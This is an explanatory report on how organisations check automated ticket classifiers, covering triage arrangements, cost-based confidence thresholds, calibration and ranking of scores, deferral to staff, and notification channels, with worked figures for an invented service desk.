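# Human oversight of automated ticket classification: notifications, unnoticed errors and correction

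## How automated ticket classification works and where people check it

A ticket is a written request or fault report that a team must handle, such as an employee's message that a laptop will not start or a bug report in a software project's issue tracker. Before anyone can work on it, somebody has to decide what it is about, how urgent it is and which team should take it. Support staff call this step triage. Many organisations now leave some or all of triage to a classifier, a model that assigns a ticket its category, priority or team.

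Most of these automatic decisions matter little, so people check few of them. Some wrong decisions remain in the records as unnoticed errors, meaning that no person has recognised them as wrong. How many remain depends a good deal on where in a ticket's path a person checks the label and what that person is looking for.

### From request to queue

For a long time, support staff classified tickets by hand. *AI-based Classification of Customer Support Tickets* (2024) describes a process in which each ticket waits until a worker reads the customer's account of the problem and sets a category, a priority and any other attributes. Companies automate this step to shorten the wait and reduce the staff's workload.

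Suppose an organisation's internal service desk, the team its employees write to for help, receives 10,000 tickets a month and sorts them into eight categories: Access, Administrative rights, Hardware, HR Support, Internal Project, Miscellaneous, Purchase and Storage. The desk is invented, but the categories come from a public collection of 47,837 tickets on which Gupta (2026) tested several classifiers in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*. The desk's ticket volume is moderate. Gupta reports that large companies' desks receive tens of thousands of tickets a month, while TeamDynamix's *The State of AI in ITSM*, a vendor's report on IT service management, uses 1,000 a week as a mid-size example. If the desk's tickets were split among the categories in the same proportions as the public collection, the largest category would receive about 2,850 a month and the smallest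 about 370.

An employee writes that she cannot open the shared finance folder. A classifier usually gets about that much text; the median ticket in Gupta's collection has 175 characters. The ticketing system passes the text to the classifier, which returns the category Access, a medium priority and the name of the team that manages permissions. The system enters these values in the ticket's fields and adds the ticket to that team's queue, or list of waiting tickets. A technician takes the ticket from the queue, restores the permission and closes the ticket. If the classifier had chosen Storage, the ticket would have gone to the wrong queue, which is called a misroute, and a storage technician would have had to notice the error and pass the ticket on.

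Category, priority and team are separate decisions, and the right category does not guarantee the right team. Arici, Putelli and colleagues, in *LLM-based Approaches for Automatic Ticket Assignment*, studied the tickets of an Italian e-learning company in 2023. Each ticket has one of 11 categories and goes to one of three departments, whose manager assigns it to a person. The three departments solved 36, 43 and 36 of the tickets about user registration, so that category was nearly useless for choosing a department. The company's largest category was a catch-all for other questions about courses. In IT Brew's *How hints in your help desk data reveal larger tech-stack issues*, one practitioner treats a dominant "other" category as a warning sign, and another recommends about ten top-level categories.

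Priority decides how long a ticket waits. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026), a language model gave each ticket one of five priority levels, and the researchers simulated response times. When the simulated team handled tickets in order of arrival instead of by priority, it mainly missed deadlines for critical tickets. A critical ticket mislabeled as low priority would presumably face similar delays.

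Large organisations have many more queues than the example desk. The tickets in *Improving IT Support by Enhancing Incident Management Process with Multi-modal Analysis* (2019) belonged to 428 groups. Tickets also often move between groups. In a sample of half a million archived tickets, *UFTR* (2020) found that the first group solved more than half, and the rest were transferred at least once. Some of those transfers were not mistakes, since one fault can need several teams. Even so, the transfers make it unrealistic to expect a classifier to get every first assignment right.

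### Rules, trained models and prompted models

Keyword rules are the simplest kind of classifier. An expert writes conditions such as "if the text contains *password*, choose Access", and the software applies them. *Escalation Prediction using Feature Engineering* (2020), a study of support at IBM, describes earlier researchers who used expert rules because some of their data had no labelled tickets to train a model on. Anyone can read a rule and see why it matched a ticket. But a rule covers only the wordings the expert thought of, so a ticket that says "it won't let me in" may not match any rule.

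A trained model instead learns from thousands of past tickets and their recorded labels. Training adjusts the model until its answers match those labels as often as possible. For a new ticket, it scores every category and assigns the one with the highest score. Gupta trained four such models on 33,486 tickets and tested them on 9,567 others. The best, a small neural network called DistilBERT, matched the recorded label on 87.7% of the test tickets. Logistic regression, a much simpler method that weighs single words and word pairs, matched it on 84.7%. If the example desk used the simpler model for every ticket and had one queue per category, it would produce about 1,530 misroutes a month.

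The third kind is a general language model that follows written instructions, called a prompt, and needs no training on the organisation's own tickets. Anthropic's *Ticket Routing*, a guide for developers, describes a prompt that contains the ticket, the list of permitted categories and a few worked examples, and asks for brief reasoning followed by exactly one category. Code then extracts the category from the reply and passes it to the ticketing system. Adding a category means editing the list, whereas a trained model would need new labelled tickets. When dozens of categories make the list unwieldy, the guide suggests a tree, in which the model uses one prompt to pick a broad group and a second to pick a category within it.

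The kinds overlap in practice. *TeleDoCTR* (2026), a system for telecommunications faults, uses a language model that its developers trained further on past tickets to write the name of the responsible team.

Prompting is convenient, but category names give a model little information about how a particular organization uses them. On a common set of 1,000 tickets, the best prompted model in Gupta's test reached 47.7% accuracy, against 87.9% for DistilBERT. This gap may not apply to language models in general, because Gupta used small, cheap ones and gave them only category names and at most 24 examples. They had no definitions, and a label such as Internal Project is hard to apply without one. Three years earlier, Arici and colleagues had found that better instructions improved accuracy. GPT-4, then a leading model, chose the right department for 34% of tickets with a bare prompt and for 57%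 when the prompt included an employee's description of each department's work. A model trained on about 900 of the company's tickets did better still, at 65%. GPT-4 is long out of date, but a new employee with only a list of category names would face the same difficulty.

### Four arrangements, from most to least human involvement

The same classifier can require people to make a decision on every ticket or leave them with nothing to do, depending on the steps the organisation puts between the model's classification and any action based on it.

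People are most involved when the system suggests labels and a person decides. Wilk (2025) gives an insider's account of such a support desk. The company's old ticketing system had 19 forms, and employees did not know which to choose. The new one has a single form, and the software proposes a short list of ticket types and categories based on the text. A support worker then picks from the list. No label takes effect until the worker chooses it, but the worker may choose quickly and never consider a category that is missing from the list.

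In the next arrangement, the system sends the ticket straight to a queue and notifies the requester, the receiving team or a supervisor of the label it assigned. The check comes after the decision and happens only if the recipient reads the message, knows enough to judge the label and can change it.

When the system classifies a ticket and only logs the decision, nobody is notified. A person could consult the log, which holds the label, the time and perhaps the model's score. In effect, the first person to check the label is the technician who opens the ticket to solve it. That technician will probably notice a ticket that belongs to another team, because they can't finish it. A wrong priority is much easier to miss, because it affects how long the ticket waits, and that wait is over by the time anyone opens it.

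People are least involved when the system also acts on its decisions, such as by sending a reply, granting access, resetting a password or closing the ticket. ITPro's *Helping the helpdesk* contrasts the older helpdesk, where a person had to act at every stage of a ticket's life, with AI agents, programs that work out the steps towards a solution and carry them out. An error here has consequences outside the ticketing system. Closing a ticket by mistake also removes it from the queue where a technician might have caught the error.

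One desk can use several arrangements at once. It might let software handle password resets from start to finish and have a person confirm every HR Support ticket. It can also divide tickets by confidence score, which is the classifier's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. The system in *Improving IT Support by Enhancing Incident Management Process with Multi-modal Analysis* assigned a ticket automatically when its scores were above set cutoffs and otherwise left it in a queue for manual assignment.

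Survey answers suggest that organisations are spread across this range. In ITSM.tools' *The State of AI in IT for 2026*, a survey that the analyst firm ran with the vendor Atomicwork in late 2025, 36% of IT professionals said they use AI but humans make the final decisions. Another 22% allow some autonomous decisions in specific scenarios, and 16% fully trust AI to make and execute operational decisions. A later survey suggests more caution. Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) reports that 77% of companies hesitate to let AI make an operational decision without a person's approval. Both surveys covered IT operations broadly, and a manager who wouldn't let software restart a server without approval may still let it choose a ticket's category.

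### What makes a decision low-stakes

That manager is content because they assume a ticket label is a low-stakes decision. A decision is low-stakes if an error does little harm, is easy to reverse, and affects few people. The finance-folder ticket meets all three conditions. If it goes to the storage queue by mistake, one employee waits longer and a technician moves it with a click.

A misrouted ticket still needs human triage, and two teams have handled it by the time it gets it. Gupta uses illustrative prices of zero for a correct automatic route, one for human triage and five for a misroute. At those prices, sending all 10,000 of the example desk's tickets to a person costs 10,000 units. Letting the logistic regression model route them all costs about 7,630, even though it misroutes 15.3% of them. Automatic routing can therefore cost the desk less despite many errors, provided that five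 is a fair price for each one.

A single category can be a poor summary of a ticket. Suppose an employee asks for a replacement laptop and explains that her supervisor slammed the old one shut on her hand after she told him again to stop commenting on her body. The classifier files the ticket under Hardware, which is understandable because most of the words concern a broken device. A classifier that must return exactly one category has to leave out either the laptop or the harassment, and Anthropic's guide warns that its model may have difficulty identifying the main concern when a customer raises several issues at once. A hardware technician then reads a confidential complaint, sends out a new laptop and closes the ticket as solved without HR learning of the harassment.

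The error still affects few people, but the other two properties no longer hold. It may seriously harm the employee. Moving the ticket to HR Support a month later would correct the label, but it would not undo the delay or make the technician forget the complaint. Such errors would also have little effect on measured accuracy. If five of the month's 10,000 tickets were of this kind, misclassifying all five would lower accuracy by 0.05 percentage points.

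"Low-stakes" therefore describes the typical ticket in a stream, but a particular ticket may still be high-stakes. Having a person read everything in HR Support would miss this complaint, because it is in Hardware. An organisation can exempt sensitive categories from automation, but it still relies on the classifier to identify which tickets belong to them.

Official rules also tend to assess ticket handling as a whole rather than ticket by ticket. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires federal agencies to list their uses of AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) names 20 widely used applications that agencies may report collectively, including scheduling meetings, sorting email and "managing and prioritizing internal service or help desk tickets". An agency must report such a use individually if it finds the use high-impact. That test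 applies to the whole application, so a help desk's use of AI can fall below the high-impact threshold even if its queues contain an occasional harassment complaint.

### How common these systems are

OMB's list is also some of the best evidence from outside the software industry that automated ticket handling is ordinary, though it does not show that every agency does it. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, a small US agency, answered no to the help-desk item in its *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025). The form has fields for the product's name and the approximate number of users, but not for how many tickets the software sorts or who checks the results.

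Adoption can be slow even where the task looks simple. The 2025 inventory of the US General Services Administration (GSA) includes a classifier that routes generic tickets to the correct group, with its status given as pre-deployment. An earlier version, GSA's *AI inventory*, already described the project, when staff re-routed these tickets by hand. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of federal AI uses with a known status were pilots or not yet deployed, though it cautions that agencies report their uses inconsistently.

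Most figures on companies' use of AI come from surveys that involved a vendor, and they vary widely. In the ITSM.tools survey, 74% of IT professionals said that at least one service management team used AI. ITPro's *AI adoption rates aren’t matching IT hype* reports a survey by the vendor Auvik in which 5% of respondents used AI in their daily activities. These figures can both be accurate, because a respondent could answer yes to the first question if a single team had a chatbot. Neither figure is specific to ticket classification.

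TeamDynamix surveyed 392 IT professionals, of whom 28% reported AI in limited production and 4% reported widespread use. The widespread group represents only about 16 organisations, of which 71%, or roughly 11, had automated ticket routing and classification. ITPro's *AI was meant to simplify IT service management* reports a survey by the vendor SolarWinds, which found that AI saved respondents an average of 2.9 hours a week on ticket triage, while 47% spent more time reviewing and validating AI output. ITWeb's *AI in ITSM* notes that every respondent already used AI in some form, so the survey doesn't measure how many organisations have adopted it.

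Together, the figures suggest that many service desks use AI somewhere in their work, but far fewer use it routinely across the whole desk. None of these sources reports how many tickets a classifier sorts without anyone checking the label.

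## Confidence scores and thresholds: deciding which tickets a person sees

A desk that lets software route its tickets can use confidence scores to choose which ones a person handles instead. The desk sets a threshold, the software routes every ticket that scores at or above it, and a person routes the rest. Passing a ticket to a person is called deferral, and the share of tickets that the software routes on its own is its coverage. The threshold therefore determines how many labels reach a queue without a person checking them.

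### A rule from three costs

The best threshold depends on the cost of each outcome. In the previous section's illustration, a correct automatic route costs 0, human triage costs 1 and a misroute costs 5. If the classifier's chosen category has probability *p* of being right, automatic routing costs 5 × (1 − *p*) on average. This is no more than the cost of human triage when 5 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 1, or *p* ≥ 0.80. At *p* = 0.90, automatic routing costs 0.5 on average, so the ticket should go straight to its queue. At *p* = 0.70, it costs 1.5, so a person should triage the ticket.

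For other prices, the break-even probability is (misroute cost − triage cost) / (misroute cost − correct-route cost). If a correct route costs nothing and a misroute costs twice as much as triage, a 50% chance of being right is enough. If a misroute costs 20 times as much as triage, the chance must be at least 95%.

This reasoning is much older than ticketing software. Chow (1957), working on machines that read printed characters, assigned weights to correct recognitions, errors and rejections, in which the machine gave no answer. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the optimum rejection rule and how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-category version. If a rejection is weighted a fifth as heavily as an error, the machine should answer only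 when its probability of being right is above 0.8, and how far above doesn't matter.

Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known. A real classifier only estimates them, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate for estimated scores. A ticket with a score of 0.80 may have a 70% or a 95% chance of being in the right category. So the desk has to find out which score corresponds to an 80% chance, instead of typing 0.80 into the settings page.

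### What the threshold did on real tickets

Gupta set aside 4,784 tickets from the public ticket collection to choose each classifier's threshold, separate from the tickets used for training and testing. The separation matters because a threshold can fit the quirks of the tickets used to choose it and then do worse on new ones.

Besides logistic regression and DistilBERT, Gupta trained a linear support vector machine, which draws boundaries between categories, and a random forest, which combines the votes of 300 decision trees. For each model, Gupta tried thresholds from 0.50 to 0.90 in steps of 0.10 and kept the one with the lowest cost.

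For logistic regression that was 0.60. On the test tickets it cut the average cost from 0.763 to 0.472 per ticket, a saving of 38.1%, and reduced misroutes from 15.3% of all tickets to 3.5%. The model still routed 70.5% of the tickets by itself. Scaled to the example desk's 10,000 tickets a month, Gupta's test results give these figures:

| Threshold | Routed automatically | Misrouted | Sent to a person | Total cost |
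|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (route everything) | 10,000 | 1,530 | 0 | 7,630 |
| 0.50 | 8,100 | 640 | 1,900 | 5,100 |
| 0.60 | 7,050 | 350 | 2,950 | 4,720 |
| 0.70 | 6,010 | 190 | 3,990 | 4,940 |
| 0.80 | 4,870 | 90 | 5,130 | 5,560 |
| 0.90 | 3,370 | 20 | 6,630 | 6,730 |

At a threshold of 0.60, the software routes about 7,050 tickets, about 350 of them wrongly, and people read 2,950. The classifier would have routed about 1,770 of those correctly. People therefore spend most of their triage time on tickets that didn't need them in order to catch the other 1,180.

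A threshold of 0.60 beat 0.80, the break-even probability, because the model was underconfident and its accuracy passed 80% at a score of roughly 0.60. This can be seen from the differences between the rows of Gupta's results. The model was right about 73% of the time on tickets that scored between 0.50 and 0.60, about 85% between 0.60 and 0.70, and about 91% between 0.70 and 0.80. Only the first group was below break-even, so it took less work overall to send those tickets to a person and route the other two groups automatically. If the desk had taken the scores at face value and chosen 0.80, people would have read 2,180 more tickets a month to prevent about 265 misroutes, spending 2,180 units of work to save about 1,320.

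With the same prices, the support vector machine needed a threshold of 0.70 and DistilBERT one of 0.90, or 0.94 when Gupta searched in finer steps. The savings were similar for all four models, between 35.5% and 38.1%. DistilBERT was cheapest, at 0.396 per ticket, because it made fewer errors to begin with. A desk that replaces its classifier and keeps the old threshold could easily get far more misroutes or far more triage than it intended.

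The result depends on the costs, which Gupta assumed rather than measured. In a further analysis, a policy chosen in advance beat both routing every ticket and deferring every ticket in 14 of 16 cost combinations. When triage cost 1 and a misroute cost 10, the chosen threshold was 41.4% cheaper than the better of those two policies, but when a misroute cost 2 it was only 2.4% cheaper. A desk whose staff can redirect a ticket in seconds may therefore gain little from a threshold.

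The study also covers a single public collection, which Gupta split at random rather than by date, so it cannot show how well a threshold chosen in January would work on tickets written in June.

### Calibration and ranking

A useful confidence score has two properties that are easy to confuse. The first is calibration, which means that the scores match the share of answers that are right. For example, about 70% of tickets that score about 0.7 should be in the right category. The second is ranking, which means that right answers should generally score higher than wrong ones.

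The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error. To calculate it, an analyst sorts the tickets into bins by score, often ten of them, and finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right answers. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of tickets in each bin. For Gupta's logistic regression it was 0.107, or nearly 11 percentage points. It measures the size of the gap but not its direction, so it doesn't distinguish an underconfident model, which wastes people's time, from an overconfident one, which lets errors through. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports a signed gap. Its main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At 0.9 confidence, the squared difference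 is 0.81 for a wrong answer and 0.01 for a right one.

Ranking has its own measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) explains AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking gives 1.0 and a random one gives 0.5.

In Gupta's tests, GPT-4o-mini, with 24 example tickets in its prompt, returned a confidence of 1.000 for every ticket but was right on 45.9% of them, a calibration error of 0.541. Gupta then recalibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which uses checked tickets to convert each score into the share of answers that were right at that score, without reversing the order of any two scores. Every 1.000 became 0.480, and the calibration error fell to 0.021.

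The score was as useless as before, despite its excellent calibration on paper, because every ticket still had the same one. The AUROC was 0.500 both times, and any threshold would have routed either all of the tickets or none. With break-even at 0.80, it was sensible to route none. Of the eight combinations of language model and prompt that Gupta tested, seven deferred every ticket after recalibration. The eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, routed 19 of 1,000, all correctly.

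Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found the same split in a different task. They had a small language model answer 10,705 questions, nearly all about short passages of text, and compared ways of scoring its answers. Laya, a model built to return probabilities instead of text, was among the best calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.07. But its scores could automate only 0.2% of the work if the accepted answers had to be 95% accurate. A simple scorer trained on the language model's internal activity had a calibration error of 0.22 but could automate 62.1% at the same accuracy. Rescaling its scores cut the error to 0.006 without changing how they ranked the answers.

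A desk should therefore compare scores on ranking first, because it can fix poor calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores with a modest number of checked tickets (Gupta used 500 for each language model). This kind of rescaling can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the original score doesn't.

Fixes to confidence scores also become less effective when the work changes. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, Alves and Vermeersch's best scorer still ranked answers fairly well, but the accuracy of the answers it accepted at a fixed threshold fell from 95% to 88%. Even with a newly chosen threshold, it could automate only 20.7% of the work at 95% accuracy. They tested a single model with two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the pattern is more informative than the exact figures.

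Some systems in daily use have thresholds that look like Chow's. *SiriusHelper* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for users of Tencent's data platform. When the assistant fails to solve a problem, the problem becomes a ticket, and a second program estimates which of nine causes was behind the failure. If the most likely cause has a probability above 0.8, the program sends the ticket to that cause's owner. Otherwise a person decides. The program multiplies the probabilities of several features of the ticket as though they were independent. When features tend to occur together, this counts the same evidence more than once and can push a probability past 0.8 too easily. Whether 0.8 is a cautious threshold depends on how often the assignments above it are right.

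### Where a language model's score comes from

Unlike a trained classifier, a prompted language model may not produce a score for each category, so developers often ask it to state its confidence along with the label. Gupta's test used such stated confidences, and all eight sets were too high.

Stated confidences also tend to bunch together. In the classification tasks of *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), the five most frequent values made up 92% of all answers. If most tickets score exactly 0.95, a desk can't use the scores to pick out the most doubtful fifth. For models that reveal the probabilities behind each word or digit they write, the study averaged over the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the written "95". This reduced the share in the top five values to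 1% and improved ranking.

Newer models do not reliably fix the problem. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with Brier scores of 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model that was among Google's latest in the test, scored 0.367, far worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. Small, cheap models are the obvious choice for sorting thousands of tickets, so this result matters more to a service desk than the flagships' scores. *ARGUS* (2026), which diagnoses faults in computing clusters for on-call engineers, stopped using the model's own confidence after it varied between runs of the same case. The system now calculates a confidence label by a fixed rule, based on how many of its tool calls worked and how many other sources it consulted.

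A desk can also use agreement as a signal, by putting the same ticket to one model several times, or to several models, and sending it to a person when the answers differ. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement among repeated answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones about twice as well as stated confidence, but took about ten times the computation. Gupta counted how many of the eight language-model set-ups chose the same category. This count ranked tickets better than the model's own stated confidence for seven of the eight set-ups, but worse for Claude Haiku with examples, the most accurate of them. Adding the logistic regression model's vote helped in every case, although a desk that already has that model would do better to use it to route the tickets.

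Models that learned from similar text can agree on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement with two other signals on hard exam questions and found none of the three reliable enough to use alone.

### Stronger models and fuller definitions

Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, tested a stronger prompted model than Gupta's, GPT-4.1, on the same ticket collection. One prompt added an English description of each category and averaged 39.3% accuracy over three samples of 200 tickets. A second prompt replaced the descriptions with guidance on how to decide and reached 40.8%. A simple trained classifier scored 88% on a sample of the same size.

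Definitions alone evidently did not close the gap. A likely reason is that the recorded labels reflect one organisation's habits. A model can learn these from thousands of examples, but not from a line of description. For example, if staff have always filed software licence requests under Purchase, a general definition of Access would not show that.

Results from contact centres are more encouraging. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) tested 22 models, many released in 2026, giving them label descriptions but no examples. The best model identified the purpose of a call correctly 82.7% of the time, choosing from 30 labels. For the outcome of a call, also with 30 labels, the best accuracy was 55.2%. Accuracy seems to depend as much on how well the categories can be explained in words as on the model.

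Nine of the 22 were decision models, a new type that picks from a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each. Their high scores were often trustworthy. JEV, one of the nine, correctly identified what a customer wanted 78.7% of the time overall and 97.1% of the time when its probability was 0.9 or more. For call outcomes, however, JEV and three of its leading rivals gave a probability that high on only 14% to 28% of calls. GPT-6-Luna-Decisions did so on 44% of calls but was right on only 75% of those. At the example desk's prices, 75% is below break-even, so using a 0.9 threshold with that model would lose money.

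The customer requests in the first of those tasks were synthetic, and phone calls differ from written tickets. Neither Laskar and colleagues nor Maiorano tested a current flagship model on an internal service desk's tickets with that desk's own definitions, so it is still unknown how much of the gap such a model would close.

### Errors with high scores

A threshold sends tickets with low confidence scores to a person, but it doesn't catch misclassified tickets with high scores. In the table above, about 20 misroutes a month remain at a threshold of 0.90, and a person who reads only deferred tickets will never see them.

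The harassment complaint inside the laptop request could well be among them. HR tickets sent to Hardware were the logistic regression model's most frequent confusion, with 191 among Gupta's 9,567 test tickets before any threshold was applied. At the example desk, that would be about 200 a month. A threshold would catch the ones with mixed vocabulary and miss those that read like ordinary hardware requests.

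Classifiers can also make confident errors on requests that belong to no existing category. Laskar and colleagues included customer requests that matched none of the options, for which the right answer was "no intent". Eight of the nine decision models recognised only 6% to 27% of them. JEV made 14 errors with a probability of 0.9 or more, and in 12 of them it had matched one of these requests to an option. Gemini-Decision-1 recognised 86.8%, so the weakness isn't inherent in such models, but a desk would have to test for it. For instance, when a company introduces a new expenses system, the first tickets about it have no category of their own, and the classifier may confidently file them under Purchase.

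Raising the threshold may not help. *VX-One* (2026), a study of software that classifies network traffic, left one family of attacks out of the training data and then tested the model on it. On one dataset, even with a threshold of 0.99, the model abstained in only 17.8% of cases on average and labelled most of the unfamiliar attacks as normal traffic. The study concludes that such a model needs recalibration on relevant data and that a stricter threshold won't fix the problem. To detect this problem, a desk must check some high-scoring tickets, for example in a random audit sample.

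### Tickets that cost more to get wrong

The three-cost rule adds 5 units for every misroute, whether the ticket is about a computer mouse or an injury. If the desk receives five harassment complaints hidden in hardware requests each month, misrouting all of them adds 25 units to a monthly total of 4,720, so they would hardly affect which threshold gives the lowest total.

The desk can instead set a separate cost for each kind of mistake. Suppose the classifier gives the laptop ticket a 90% probability of Hardware, 8% of HR Support and 2% of everything else. If every misroute costs 5, sending the ticket to Hardware has an expected cost of 0.10 × 5 = 0.5, so the software routes it. If the desk raises the cost of misrouting an HR ticket to 50, the expected cost becomes 0.08 × 50 + 0.02 × 5 = 4.1, so the ticket goes to a person. At that setting, an HR probability of about 2% is enough to trigger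 a human check.

This check uses all the probabilities, not just the highest, so it works even though Hardware is the classifier's first choice. But it works only if the classifier gives HR Support a high enough probability. At 0.1%, the ticket still goes to Hardware. The check can also create a lot of work, because many harmless hardware tickets may have a 2% chance of belonging to HR, and somebody must read them all.

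A simpler option is to set a different threshold for each category the classifier chooses. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposed this for another reason, to compensate for errors in the estimated probabilities. It reports a better balance of errors and rejections than with Chow's single threshold. At the example desk, a strict threshold for HR Support would stop misclassified hardware requests from reaching HR, but it would not catch the laptop complaint, because the classifier labelled that ticket Hardware.

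Thresholds can also depend on what the software is about to do. In the customer-support system described in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026), a second model scores each critical action before the software carries it out, and a person takes over if the score is low. Less critical actions may go ahead without this check. A service desk could likewise let the software route a ticket at a score of 0.60 but require a much higher score to close it.

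### The number of people available

The cheapest threshold can send staff more tickets than they can triage. At 0.60, the example desk sends them 2,950 tickets a month, or about 140 per working day. If staff can handle only 2,000 a month, the desk must lower the threshold to about 0.50. Staff then receive 1,900 tickets, and misroutes rise from 350 to 640.

*When to Trust the Map* (2026), which concerns security flaws in vehicles, treats setting thresholds as a choice of operating mode. Its system confirms high-scoring matches automatically, sends medium-scoring ones to an analyst and holds the rest until more evidence arrives. The operators can shift work between the software and the analysts by changing the thresholds, without retraining. Holding a case may suit a catalogue of security flaws, but it is less suitable for a ticket from an employee who can't log in.

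A fixed threshold also produces an uneven workload. On the morning of an outage, hundreds of unusual tickets may fall below it. The desk could instead send a fixed number of tickets to a person each day, starting with the lowest scores. The scores would have to rank tickets well but wouldn't need to be calibrated. This keeps the workload steady, but automatic routing then varies in accuracy.

Either way, the assumed cost of 1 for human triage holds only while people keep up with the deferred tickets. A deferred ticket waits until somebody reads it, so the safeguard can delay an urgent ticket because it is oddly worded. The category score can't be used to detect this risk, because it measures uncertainty about the ticket's subject, not about how soon it needs attention.

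### Learning when to defer

Gupta's calculation holds only if people route every deferred ticket correctly. If they misroute some, deferral costs more than 1 and the break-even probability drops. With a human error rate of 10%, a deferred ticket costs 1 + 0.10 × 5 = 1.5 on average, so automatic routing has the lower average cost above a probability of 0.70 instead of 0.80.

Human error rates also differ from ticket to ticket. A two-word ticket such as "access problem" may be hard for both the classifier and the triage worker. If the classifier has a 70% chance of being right and the worker only 60%, the expected cost is 1.5 for automatic routing and 3 for deferral, so deferral is worse. An ordinary threshold would still defer the ticket, because it depends only on the classifier's confidence.

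Learning to defer addresses this by training the classifier together with the option of passing a case to a human expert. Training rewards the system for handing over the tickets that the person classifies better than it does. With an ordinary threshold, developers build the classifier first and the rejection rule afterwards, which *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* calls sequential learning. This is easier because they can use any standard classifier.

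Joint training needs records of people's decisions on many tickets, along with reliable correct labels. A desk that already uses a threshold has human decisions mainly for tickets the classifier scored with low confidence, so it has little evidence of how accurately its staff would classify the rest. The records also reflect the skills of particular people, so the learned split of tickets between classifier and staff may no longer suit the team when an experienced triage worker leaves.

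*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* describes software that first works as an assistant to human operators. Their feedback trains a model that later scores the software's proposed actions by estimating whether each one is correct, not whether it matches what the operator would have done. The developers set the score threshold to meet a required precision (the share of automatic actions that are correct) and keep measuring precision for each group of issues. If precision for a group falls below the requirement, the system goes back to assisting operators on those issues and learns from their feedback.

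## Notifications: telling people what the system decided

At a threshold of 0.60, the example desk's software routes about 7,050 tickets a month, about 350 of them to the wrong queue. Nobody reads these tickets before they reach a queue. Staff can still catch an error early if they learn what the software decided and have some reason to doubt it, so the desk has to choose whom to tell, when, and about which decisions.

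### Six ways to tell people

| Channel | Who sees the decision | When | If they ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label on the ticket | Anyone who opens the ticket | On opening it | The label stands |
| Immediate message | A person or a team's chat channel | Within seconds | The label stands and newer messages bury this one |
| Review queue | The reviewers | When they reach the ticket | The ticket waits, if the desk holds it there |
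| Periodic digest | Its assignee or subscribers | Daily or weekly, for example | The label stands until somebody reads a later digest |
| Dashboard | Anyone who visits the page | Whenever they visit | The label stands |
| Message to the requester | The person who filed the ticket | Before or just after filing | The label stands |

With most of these channels, silence counts as agreement. With a review queue, the desk can instead hold each ticket until somebody responds, but that amounts to deferral and causes the same delays.

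A dashboard can show patterns across tickets, such as Hardware receiving twice its usual share this week, but it won't reveal a harassment complaint inside a laptop request, because that ticket adds only one to the Hardware count.

Immediate messages suit urgent tickets, but the desk needs a rule for identifying them. *Weekly Update* (2026), from the software hosting company GitHub, advises teams to combine automatic labelling with rules that page them about any issue labelled security or critical. This saves someone from watching the issue tracker, but if the classifier misses a security problem, nobody is paged. A desk could instead base the rule on the classifier's probabilities, as in the earlier check for possible HR tickets.

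Only the requester knows what she meant. If the employee with the broken laptop reads that her request has gone to the hardware team, she can see that HR doesn't have it. Employees at Wilk's company could not tell which of 19 forms to use, and a bare category name in the notification would probably puzzle them as much. "The hardware team will replace your laptop" is easier to check than "Category: Hardware".

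### One notice in twenty

If the desk notified its staff of every automatic decision, it would send 7,050 notices a month, or about 336 per working day. One in 20 would concern an error, so staff would have to check an average of 19 correct labels for every error they found.

The desk could instead use an error detector, a second program that looks for labels likely to be wrong. If it catches 80% of the errors and flags 10% of the correct decisions, it flags 280 of the 350 errors and 670 of the 6,700 correct decisions, for a total of 950 notices. Just under 30% of the notices concern errors, and 70 errors produce no notice.

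| Decisions that produce a notice | Notices a month | Real errors among them | Share that are real | Errors without a notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 7,050 | 350 | 5% | 0 |
| 80% of errors, 10% of correct decisions | 950 | 280 | 29% | 70 |
| 95% of errors, 10% of correct decisions | 1,000 | 330 | 33% | 20 |
| 80% of errors, 2% of correct decisions | 410 | 280 | 68% | 70 |

Reducing false flags greatly increases the share of flagged decisions that are actually wrong, while catching more errors barely changes it, because correct decisions outnumber errors 19 to one.

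If a check costs 1 unit, like human triage, and a prevented misroute saves 5, as in the earlier sections, checking all 7,050 decisions costs 7,050 units and saves at most 1,750. Checking only the 950 decisions flagged by the detector costs 950 units and saves up to 1,400. For the desk to break even, staff have to recognise at least 190 of the 280 flagged errors before the tickets reach the wrong team.

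The figures assumed for the detector would be hard to achieve. Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 would also send more tickets to people, but only about 15% of the extra tickets would be misroutes. To do about twice as well, a detector needs information that the confidence score doesn't contain, such as a second model's output.

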